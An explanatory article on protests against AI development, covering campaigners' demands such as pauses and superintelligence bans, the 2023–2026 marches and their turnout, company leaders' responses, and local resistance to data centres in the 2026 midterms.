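# Mass protest over AI development: its precedents, its likely forms, and the choice between moderate and radical strategy

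## What is a mass protest, and how could one change the course of a technology?

Protest over artificial intelligence (AI) is organised public opposition to how companies build and use AI systems. Some campaigners oppose building the most powerful systems at all. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead that work, with Chinese developers some months behind. Their models write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some protesters fear that later systems could reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and that its makers might be unable to control. Others have more immediate concerns, such as lost jobs, surveillance, or data centres'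 use of land and water.

### What the protesters ask for

Regulation is the mildest and vaguest demand. At a London march on 5 December 2026, Ioan Marc Jones, a spokesperson for the campaign group Pull the Plug, asked for "people-led regulation", according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Jones meant rules that the large technology companies and their executives have not shaped.

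A *pause* is a halt to training more powerful AI models until agreed safeguards exist; some groups call it a freeze or a moratorium. Campaigners differ over what the halt should wait for. People who marched on the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 wanted stronger safeguards and international rules first, along with a treaty to limit what advanced AI can do, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that the organisers of a national walkout in the United States that October wanted the freeze to last until ordinary people had a stronger voice in the uses of AI, received part of the wealth it creates and were better protected from its dangers. A freeze on those terms could last much longer than one that ends when a model passes a safety test, because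 dividing up the economic gains would take years of politics.

Companies can answer the demand for a pause by saying that a developer who stops alone will fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might gain if all held back, yet each does better by pressing on. A *conditional pause* is meant to solve this problem. The campaign Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the campaign's marches, admired the demand because companies could conceivably meet it, and would not have joined a march against AI in general. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until the others match it, so it is easy to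 make insincerely. Without some means of checking what labs in other countries are training, no company could tell whether the others had credibly paused, so none would ever have to act on its promise.

A ban on superintelligence would apply to future systems and leave today's chatbots in use. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a call for such a ban, defining superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In the wording reprinted by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, the ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be safe, and strong public support. The civil-resistance group Stop AI instead wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently.

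In September 2026, two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower standard than outperforming everyone at most tasks, and lawyers could argue over whether some existing models already meet it. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

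The remaining demand is a halt to new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) reports that protesters there made this demand on energy and environmental grounds. In Denver, people who joined the October walkout gathered outside the Public Utilities Commission and called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. A state or city can refuse a data centre without waiting for a treaty, so this demand can be put to a much more local authority than any of the others can.

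### When a protest becomes a mass protest

A *mass protest* is a street protest, walkout or strike that brings out tens of thousands of people or more in one country, at once or in a sustained wave. The threshold is a convention that separates events of very different sizes. Roughly 1,000 people joined PauseAI UK's march in London on 21 November 2026. The organisers of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, in the United States, chose as their model the protest of 12 June 1982, when, by the campaign's count, one million people filled Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

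Protests can grow quickly. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what movements achieve, gives the example of Leipzig in East Germany. Between 150 and 200 people demonstrated there on 15 January 1989, and from 16 October the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000. But Giugni cautions that without Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and the cracks in the communist alliance, the crowds would hardly have had such dramatic effects and might never have grown so large. A huge turnout can therefore be a result of a government's weakening as well as a cause of its fall.

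Protest movements often grow after a *trigger event*, a sudden, widely reported incident that turns existing worry into participation. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an analysis from the research group Social Change Lab, cites the Chernobyl reactor disaster, which mobilised opponents of nuclear power. According to the analysis, such events mostly enlarge existing movements and seldom create new ones. A single big march is not a movement under the definition Giugni borrows from the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, which requires a sustained challenge to the people in power on behalf of a disadvantaged population.

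### The routes from the street to a decision

Unless protesters physically stop something, they depend on what other people then decide: voters, legislators, executives, staff.

Often the most protesters can hope for at the start is to get their issue onto the political agenda. Politicians face more problems than they have time for, so an issue needs *salience*, the weight people give it compared with other issues, before anyone acts on it. Salience is different from opinion, since a person can favour strict AI rules for years without it ever affecting their vote. In 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London, and the UK Parliament took up the phrase "climate emergency", according to Waging Nonviolence.

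Protest can also change what people think. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaigners against slavery, who Miller thinks won over the public very quickly. Changing the law took longer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the 1807 Act against the slave trade came two decades after the abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, and that full abolition took about three decades more. That would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

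Public opinion matters more to politicians when they fear it could lose them an election. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible presidential candidates rushed to release plans for AI in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, though general unease among voters may explain this better than protest does.

A protest can influence legislators well before an election because they treat it as evidence of what citizens want. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) describes how a politician who sees a demonstration on the news gets cues about how many people care, who they are, how strongly they feel and what they are asking for. The sociologist Charles Tilly had summed up the qualities that impress power-holders as worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A strong showing suggests a bloc of voters who could affect the politician's re-election. The politician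 may then give the issue more weight, move closer to the protesters' position, or form an intention to act. To test this, Wouters and Walgrave showed elected politicians in Belgium different versions of a television report on an asylum protest, and found that numbers and unity had the largest effect on them. Publicity for a protest can also prompt its opponents to organise.

The political scientist LaGina Gause, whose work The World (2020) described, argues that some forms of protest move legislators more when the protesters are less privileged. This could be because someone who gives up a day's pay to march shows stronger concern than someone who can easily spare the afternoon.

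Companies don't answer to voters, but protesters can put pressure on them through their customers. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Drivers, especially in Germany, switched to other petrol stations, Shell's sales fell, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni cautions that even in this case someone else, such as a politician, may have persuaded Shell. Most claimed victories are open to the same doubt. Researchers therefore value *natural experiments*, which use chance variation, such as rain on the day of a march, to separate cause from correlation.

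Companies also depend on their employees. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for using AI in warfare, after its staff protested. The San Francisco marchers of September 2026 tried to use the same dependence when they called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. Investors can also influence companies, and some climate campaigners have become activist shareholders in energy firms for that reason.

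Swaying insiders through protest differs from an *inside strategy*, which seeks change through expert advice, lobbying and jobs in companies or government instead of public pressure. People worried about AI safety relied mostly on an inside strategy for years. Their results included the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded the order.

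### Two kinds of success

The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and measured their success in two ways. *Acceptance* means that opponents or officials come to treat a group as a legitimate voice for the people it claims to represent. *New advantages* are gains for those people, such as a law, a wage rise or a cancelled project. Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson held that a movement could succeed in one way by ceasing to be an outsider, even if it achieved none of its policy goals.

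Acceptance and gains can come separately. A ministry might invite PauseAI UK to every consultation and still permit every training run, an example of what Gamson called co-optation. A government might also impose a pause after some disaster but go on ignoring the people who had marched for one, an example of what he called pre-emption. The value of acceptance depends on the grievance. Campaigners who fear extinction within a decade gain little from being consulted if the training continues. A trade union that must bargain over AI year after year may value being consulted more than any single concession.

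### Radical aims and radical tactics

A group may be radical in its aims, asking for far-reaching change, or in its tactics, using confrontational or illegal methods. Aims and tactics can each be radical or moderate, and campaigns outside AI include examples of all four combinations.

| | Conventional, lawful tactics | Confrontational or illegal tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited aims** | The consumer boycott of Shell, 1995: drivers bought petrol elsewhere to change the fate of one oil installation | Insulate Britain: activists blocked major roads to get homes insulated |
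| **Far-reaching aims** | The British abolitionists: a lobbying and public campaign to end a trade on which much of the economy rested | Extinction Rebellion, 2019: activists disrupted central London to demand net-zero British emissions by 2025 |

Most AI protest groups have so far pursued far-reaching aims by lawful means, and several, including PauseAI, forbid their members to break the law. What people consider radical also changes over time. Many Britons thought ending the slave trade was an extreme idea in 1787, but their grandchildren thought it was obviously right.

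Confrontational tactics include *direct action*, protest that itself interrupts what it opposes, such as a blockade or an invaded meeting. Blockading a data-centre building site would be direct action in this strict sense, but Insulate Britain's roadblocks were not, because the drivers they held up were not responsible for cold houses. *Bridge-building leadership*, at the other end of the scale, means seeking allies across parties and causes by limiting demands and tactics to what all of them can accept.

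Groups in different cells of the grid still affect one another. The *radical flank effect* is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's radical groups have on its moderate ones. Real groups with radical tactics also tend to have radical aims, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the public is reacting to. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports an experiment that separated them. Participants read about an animal-rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins or blocked meat producers' offices and doused streets with blood. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group, so any difference in how they judged it had to come from what they had read about the first.

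Insulate Britain may be an example of such an effect outside an experiment. The group said its action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the unpopular roadblocks with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Transformer reports that more moderate organisations working on the issue then gained ground and helped change policy.

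## What protests against AI development have there been so far?

Nearly every protest over AI development has drawn fewer than 1,000 people, and the earliest drew only a few. In May 2023 a handful of people protested outside a London talk by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The same year Alistair Stewart called the first protest by PauseAI UK, the British branch of an international campaign for a pause, outside the London office of Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. According to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), the only other person who came was Joseph Miller, who now leads the branch.

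### Small protests outside the labs, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI then called protests for 21 October 2023 in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, shortly before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The organisers wanted governments to ban companies from building superintelligence. They argued that controls should apply before training starts, because it is very hard to stop a new capability from spreading once it exists. They asked company leaders, who had signed statements about the danger, only to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle.

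In the summer of 2025 PauseAI protested at DeepMind's London office over a narrower complaint, that DeepMind had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without honouring its commitments on risk assessment. More than 60 British politicians then signed an open letter from PauseAI UK making the same complaint. A couple of months later Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was part of the reason. That is plausible, but *TIME* magazine publicised the lapse when the letter came out, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the press coverage.

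In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and DeepMind. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, was one of the strikers at DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) describes his demand as a freeze on AI development. Stop The AI Race, the campaign he later founded, says the main request of its protest at DeepMind that month was a conditional pause, a much weaker demand. A hunger strike needs only one or two people, so it suited a cause that could not yet draw a crowd. Hunger strikes show extreme commitment, but the Belgian politicians whom Wouters and Walgrave studied responded most to numbers and unity.

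### The marches of 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched through the King's Cross area of London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly on the harms AI already causes. The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a mixed crowd. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, three picture-book makers had come because AI companies were copying their work, and many people brought up data centres and water. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated AI news that week, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it.

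Trazzi's campaign held its first march in San Francisco in March, from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It marched again on 11 July, and accounts of the mood differ. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, found the crowd "goofy and polite" and enjoyed the marching band, while Financial Express reports that Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These accounts can both be true, but newspapers will tend to report the chants, which matters to a campaign seeking agreement from Altman and Amodei.

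Public attention to AI risk jumped in early September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Miller told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked, and PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. Two days later, Stop the AI Race rallied in San Francisco on the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The marchers went on from the companies' offices to City Hall and asked local officials to declare an AI state of emergency (Africanews, 2026, *À San Francisco, des manifestants réclament une pause dans la course*). A few dozen people attended the rally, compared with nearly 43,000 at the conference.

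The national walkout of 20 October was held in far more places than any earlier protest. Irreplaceable, launched that August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, organised rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race.

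On 14 November, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities, including Washington, Montreal, Berlin and Paris. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the marchers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The French group Pause IA planned its Paris route from the American embassy to the Chinese one to make the same point (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*).

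Two marches then took place in London, two weeks apart. PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November, with placards and chants that were mostly about the future. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, who all raised human extinction. Pull the Plug's "March Against the Machines" on 5 December also went from the BBC towards Downing Street, but its marchers mostly complained about things that had already happened. In ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), a bookkeeper named Jacqueline said AI was putting people out of work and taking up farmland while "those at the top are getting rich". A News reported that residents fighting data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. More than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion, according to LaPresse's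 *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had marched together in February, in roughly equal numbers, but by winter they were drawing separate crowds for different demands.

PauseAI's Swedish branch organised a march in Stockholm on 5 December (Techkoll, *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen*, 2026). Protesters wanted Sweden's new government to do more to control AI (Johansson, *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus*, 2026). Jonas von Essen, a memory champion who helped organise the march, told Swedish television that there might not be many more chances to demonstrate before it was too late (Omni, *Hundratals demonstrerar*).

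People in other countries have protested over particular uses of AI. In the summer of 2025, voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning after a public agency used a dead colleague's voice without permission. That same summer, animation workers protested at the Annecy festival in France with the support of more than 20 European unions.

### How large were the crowds?

The table lists protests over AI development for which a reporter or an organiser gave a turnout figure. Organisers have a motive to overstate it, and reporters often give only vague numbers such as "hundreds".

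| Date | Place | Size, and whose figure | Organiser | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, at Google DeepMind | 2 (organiser, in Foot) | PauseAI UK | Stop the next generation of AI |
| Summer 2025 | London, at Google DeepMind | A few dozen (press: Transformer) | PauseAI | Honour safety commitments |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at its peak (press: Transformer); 500 over the whole day (organiser: Pull the Plug) | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | Company heads to back a pause |
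| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (organiser, in Financial Express) | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 (press: Financial Express); "low hundreds" (marcher: Sloan) | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen (press: Torrez); dozens (press: Africanews) | Stop the AI Race | Pause, safeguards and a treaty |
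| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office (press: KQED) | Irreplaceable | Freeze |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 (press: La Nación) | Stop the AI Race | US–China treaty banning superintelligence |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 (organiser, in La Nación) | Pause IA | International treaty |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Hundreds (press: A News, Yeni Şafak); roughly 1,000 (press: ETV Bharat) | PauseAI UK | Pause |
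| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds (press: A News, LaPresse) | Pull the Plug | Regulation; halt to new data centres |
| 5 December 2026 | Stockholm | Up to 800 (press: Johansson); several hundred (press: Omni) | PauseAI Sweden | Pause |

Protests grew in London but not in San Francisco. PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 marchers would have become about 700 by late November. The reported counts of "hundreds" and "roughly 1,000" are both consistent with that figure, so they are too vague to show whether growth is speeding up. San Francisco turnout peaked in July and was lower in both September and November, even though interest in AI risk was much higher by then.

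The walkout took place at 50 sites, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, where a large crowd would have mattered most. If every site had drawn that few, the national total would have been about 1,200. Reaching 10,000 people, the least that could count as a mass protest, would have taken an average of 200 per site. Some campuses may well have drawn that many, but a protest outside the best-known AI company, in a city full of AI workers and AI critics, should have found it easier than most to attract a crowd.

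The day of the week probably explains part of the difference in turnout. Both crowds of two dozen gathered on working days, a Thursday and a Tuesday, while all the crowds of 100 or more in the table whose exact dates are known gathered on Saturdays. Joining a Tuesday walkout means missing work or class. Gause's argument about protests that demand more of participants suggests that this would impress legislators more, but most supporters were evidently not ready to make that sacrifice.

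PauseAI (2026) called the February march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, Trazzi called the one in March the biggest AI safety protest in American history, and Pull the Plug described its December march as one of the largest against AI to date. These claims may all be true, because the earlier crowds were so small.

Protests against AI infrastructure have been much larger. In Edinburgh, 6,000 people marched to the Scottish Parliament against data centres, according to Lebanon24's *تمرّد على عمالقة التكنولوجيا*. In *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, Maxwell (2026) reported that tens of thousands protested in the Philippines against a US-backed manufacturing and data hub. That is enough people for a mass protest, but their grievances were local, such as water, electricity and the displacement of Indigenous people.

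### How the conditional pause would work

A conditional pause binds a company only if every other major lab "credibly does the same". To see why a campaign would choose such a hedged demand, consider how a lab's chief executive might rank four outcomes:

1. Every lab pauses.
2. Every lab keeps racing.
3. This lab pauses while its rivals race on.
4. This lab races on while its rivals pause.

Executives who refuse to pause AI development usually point to the risk of stopping while a rival continues. A promise to pause only if rivals do too removes that risk. An executive who sincerely prefers everyone pausing to everyone continuing therefore loses nothing by making the promise. One who refuses has to give some other reason, such as doubting that anyone could check compliance, or wanting to win. Demanding the promise can therefore reveal an executive's reasons for refusing, even if nobody ever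 pauses.

The promises might not start a pause by themselves, however. If "does the same" means making the promise, the pause would begin when the last lab signed up. If it means pausing, every lab could keep its promise while waiting for the others to stop first, and no pause would begin. The campaign's invitation to its second march suggests the second reading, since it asked whether each company head would pause if every other major AI company "pauses". In that case, the labs would also need to agree on a starting date.

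They would also have to agree on which labs count as major. The condition covers every major lab in the world, including Chinese ones, so a single company could release all the others from the promise by refusing. A lab therefore risks little by making the promise, but the pause would be fragile.

Outcome 4 determines how strict the checking must be. If the labs would all rather stop together than race ahead alone, they need only enough information to trust one another. If some would secretly prefer to be the only one still training, as in a prisoner's dilemma, they will cheat whenever they think they can hide it, so the others can rely on their promises only as far as inspections can verify them.

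The demand would leave existing models in use. Sloan points out that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, often says businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb today's models even if development stopped now. Sloan argues for a pause because nobody really understands how these models work, yet they already have deep effects on the economy and on people's minds. This argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. People who think the next models will cure diseases or end drudgery can reply that delay would also harm people. Sloan's argument is stronger against the current speed of development, with new models every few weeks or months, than against development itself.

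### What the company heads have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given the campaign its best-known answer. When a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause in a January 2026 interview, Hassabis replied "I think so", according to Financial Express. Stop the AI Race describes him as open to a conditional pause, and a PauseAI press release the next month said he "would support a pause in principle". Both descriptions are a little firmer than his reply. Campaigners had asked DeepMind for a public commitment four months before the interview, though it is unclear whether their request prompted the question. His answer to a hypothetical question falls short of that commitment.

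According to the campaign, Amodei said at Davos the same month that if only Anthropic and DeepMind were in the race, they would "figure something out". But OpenAI, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies are racing too. The campaign also complains that in February of that year Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause once its own systems became too dangerous. That promise did not depend on what rivals did, so withdrawing it would be consistent with accepting a pause that rivals also joined, since both follow from an unwillingness to stop alone.

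Anthropic has since gone further than any other company. In a post that Sloan quotes, its research institute, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The institute promised research on systems for verifying such a pause. If those systems existed, it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That comes close to what the marchers want, but the post came from the institute and not the chief executive, and "we expect that we would" is a weaker commitment than "we will". Most importantly, the pause depends on verification systems that do not yet exist.

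The campaign also calls on OpenAI to honour its charter, a founding statement of principles, which the campaign says commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level. That commitment would end the race but leave the leading lab free to continue. A conditional pause would stop the leading lab too, so Altman could honour the charter and still refuse the marchers' demand.

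The companies had not directly answered the campaign's demand when Financial Express covered the July march. In September their leaders sounded more alarmed. Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and two days later Altman listed losing control of the future to AI among the ways progress could go very badly. Neither statement included a promise to stop. Irreplaceable quoted both on its page for the October walkout. The marches are unlikely to have prompted the statements, which came months after the last sizeable march but only days after Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed it.

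### Checking a pause, and the turn to governments

According to the Anthropic Institute's post, a verification system must let developers confirm that others around the world have stopped or slowed, and must prevent anyone from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead.

The most promising place to start is hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments could track where the chips go, and inspectors could visit the data centres that hold many of them. Electricity use is another clue, because it is hard to hide at a large data centre.

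Inspectors would have a harder time working out what the chips are doing. Under a pause, companies would go on selling access to their existing models, which uses the same kinds of machines as training new ones, so inspectors couldn't tell from busy chips alone whether a company was training. They would need a way to distinguish the two without seeing trade secrets or customers' data. Researchers could also keep looking for better training methods with modest amounts of hardware, so a company might end a pause well ahead of where it started.

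The campaigners addressed company heads in the spring and summer of 2026, then Trump and Xi in November. They may have switched because governments can arrange inspections of data centres in each other's countries, whereas a chief executive can't send inspectors into a rival's. Clémence Peyrot, who runs Pause IA, told the news agency AFP that only a treaty between states can stop the race, because companies can't be trusted to guarantee people's safety.

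The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research centre that warns that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft of such an agreement in May, according to La Nación. The draft is modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The comparison is imperfect because that treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China first, since their companies are the closest to building it.

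## How do data-centre neighbours, tech employees and customers resist AI?

Instead of waiting for a treaty, some opponents of AI have put pressure on officials and companies that a much smaller group can influence. Neighbours of a proposed data centre lobby the officials who must approve it, tech employees withhold their cooperation, and customers take their money elsewhere.

### Why neighbours can stop a data centre

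In most places a company can release a new AI model without permission, but it needs permits to put up a building. Brookings, an American research institute, gives this as a reason people with much broader worries about AI have turned against data centres. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, calls the buildings a "very physical, concrete object of protest" in a feature on Formosa Deportiva's website.

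Opponents can often stop a project at the zoning stage, when officials decide what may be built on a piece of land. Developers often want farmland, which the local council must first rezone for industry. The town council of Leesburg, Indiana, refused to rezone a 554-acre site, The American Prospect (2025) reports, and the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre that former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for in person. In October 2024 the aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from the uses the town's zoning code allowed, which blocked a large project.

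State regulators oversee what American utilities charge, so residents can also argue at utility hearings that households will pay for the power lines and power plants a data centre needs. Georgia's voters elect their state's utility regulators, and Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reports that rising electricity bills were a theme of the 2025 campaigns there.

Officials can also declare a moratorium on new projects while they write rules. More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved moratoria or bans before the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments acting before any developer has proposed a project, so that residents don't have to organise against each one. Politicians who approve projects also risk losing office. Heatmap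 reports that voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, removed two commissioners days after they had backed a rezoning request for a data centre.

Residents of Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio, used several of these methods in turn after Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre there in 2025. Angela Huffman, a resident who runs the campaign group Farm Action, describes their campaign in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized Voters*. Residents filled public meetings and questioned city officials about the approval process until Smartland withdrew its zoning request. Another developer could have applied later, so they worked with lawyers on an amendment that would prohibit any data centre drawing more than 25 megawatts.

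Campaigners in Upper Sandusky first thought they needed 155 valid signatures to put a limit on data-centre power on the November ballot. They handed in 301 on 3 August, but officials accepted only 192, and the campaigners then learned that the city charter required 212. With hours left, they collected 50 more and finished with 229 valid signatures. More than 76% of voters then approved the limit. The site that Oracle and OpenAI are building at Port Washington, Wisconsin, is to draw 1.3 gigawatts, about fifty times as much as Upper Sandusky now allows.

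Campaigners in Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centres, have had a similar surge in support. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green-belt land, says in the Formosa Deportiva feature that its supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000. Its director, Kat Jones, calls the effort "a campaign of nerds" because supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests. This work suits British planning disputes, where officials are supposed to weigh the grounds for objections rather than just count the objectors. However, joining a supporter list takes little effort, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of activism.

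### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Several organisations count the American projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae counted 16 cancellations between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and ended four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. According to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), Heatmap Pro, a data service from Heatmap, put the investment lost in those three months at about $130 billion, which is twice Relae's estimate.

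Data Center Watch's figures include projects that opponents have only delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of the year, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the tracker's figures for the second. Fortune (2026) reports that the risk analyst Miquel Vila counted at least 48 blocked or stalled projects in 2025.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
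|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vila, in Fortune | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

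The dollar figures are rough, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. They also cover planned projects, some of which might have failed without any protest. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 will be late, with trouble getting electricity a big reason alongside local resistance. A developer who can't get power may withdraw from a town where residents are also protesting, and a tracker could count the withdrawal as a result of the protest. The same caution applies to Heatmap Pro's finding that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled.

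Data centres can also go ahead after residents vote against them. Residents of Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. Developers elsewhere have started fighting back in court, with some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Yet the risk of rejection can hurt even projects that officials approve, because lenders dislike uncertainty. The American Prospect links that risk to the withdrawal of Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, from a $10 billion data-centre deal with Oracle in Michigan, though Blue Owl was also responding to changing market sentiment about AI spending.

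### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided between 41 and 47 local measures on data centres, depending on the count. By most counts the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, explains that a project was already in progress there and that local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cut the town's revenue. Elsewhere the average margin for restriction was 49 percentage points.

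Campaigns needed few people to win each of these votes. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restriction, across 47 measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1.

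The measures varied widely. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that communities in Maine approved 180-day pauses, while one in Kansas banned the most water-intensive data centres for ten years and allowed only another public vote to lift the ban. The Week's *Data centers* summarises The Washington Post's view that voters were "demanding better terms" and not rejecting data centres altogether. That fits the temporary pauses and the measures requiring public approval for large projects, but fits less well in Ohio, where voters in 11 municipalities passed outright bans.

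Data centres also became an issue in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger for a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and unseated Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed the industry but switched sides during the year.

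It is harder to show that data centres decided these races. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But a voter can name any number of major factors, and Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters were more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

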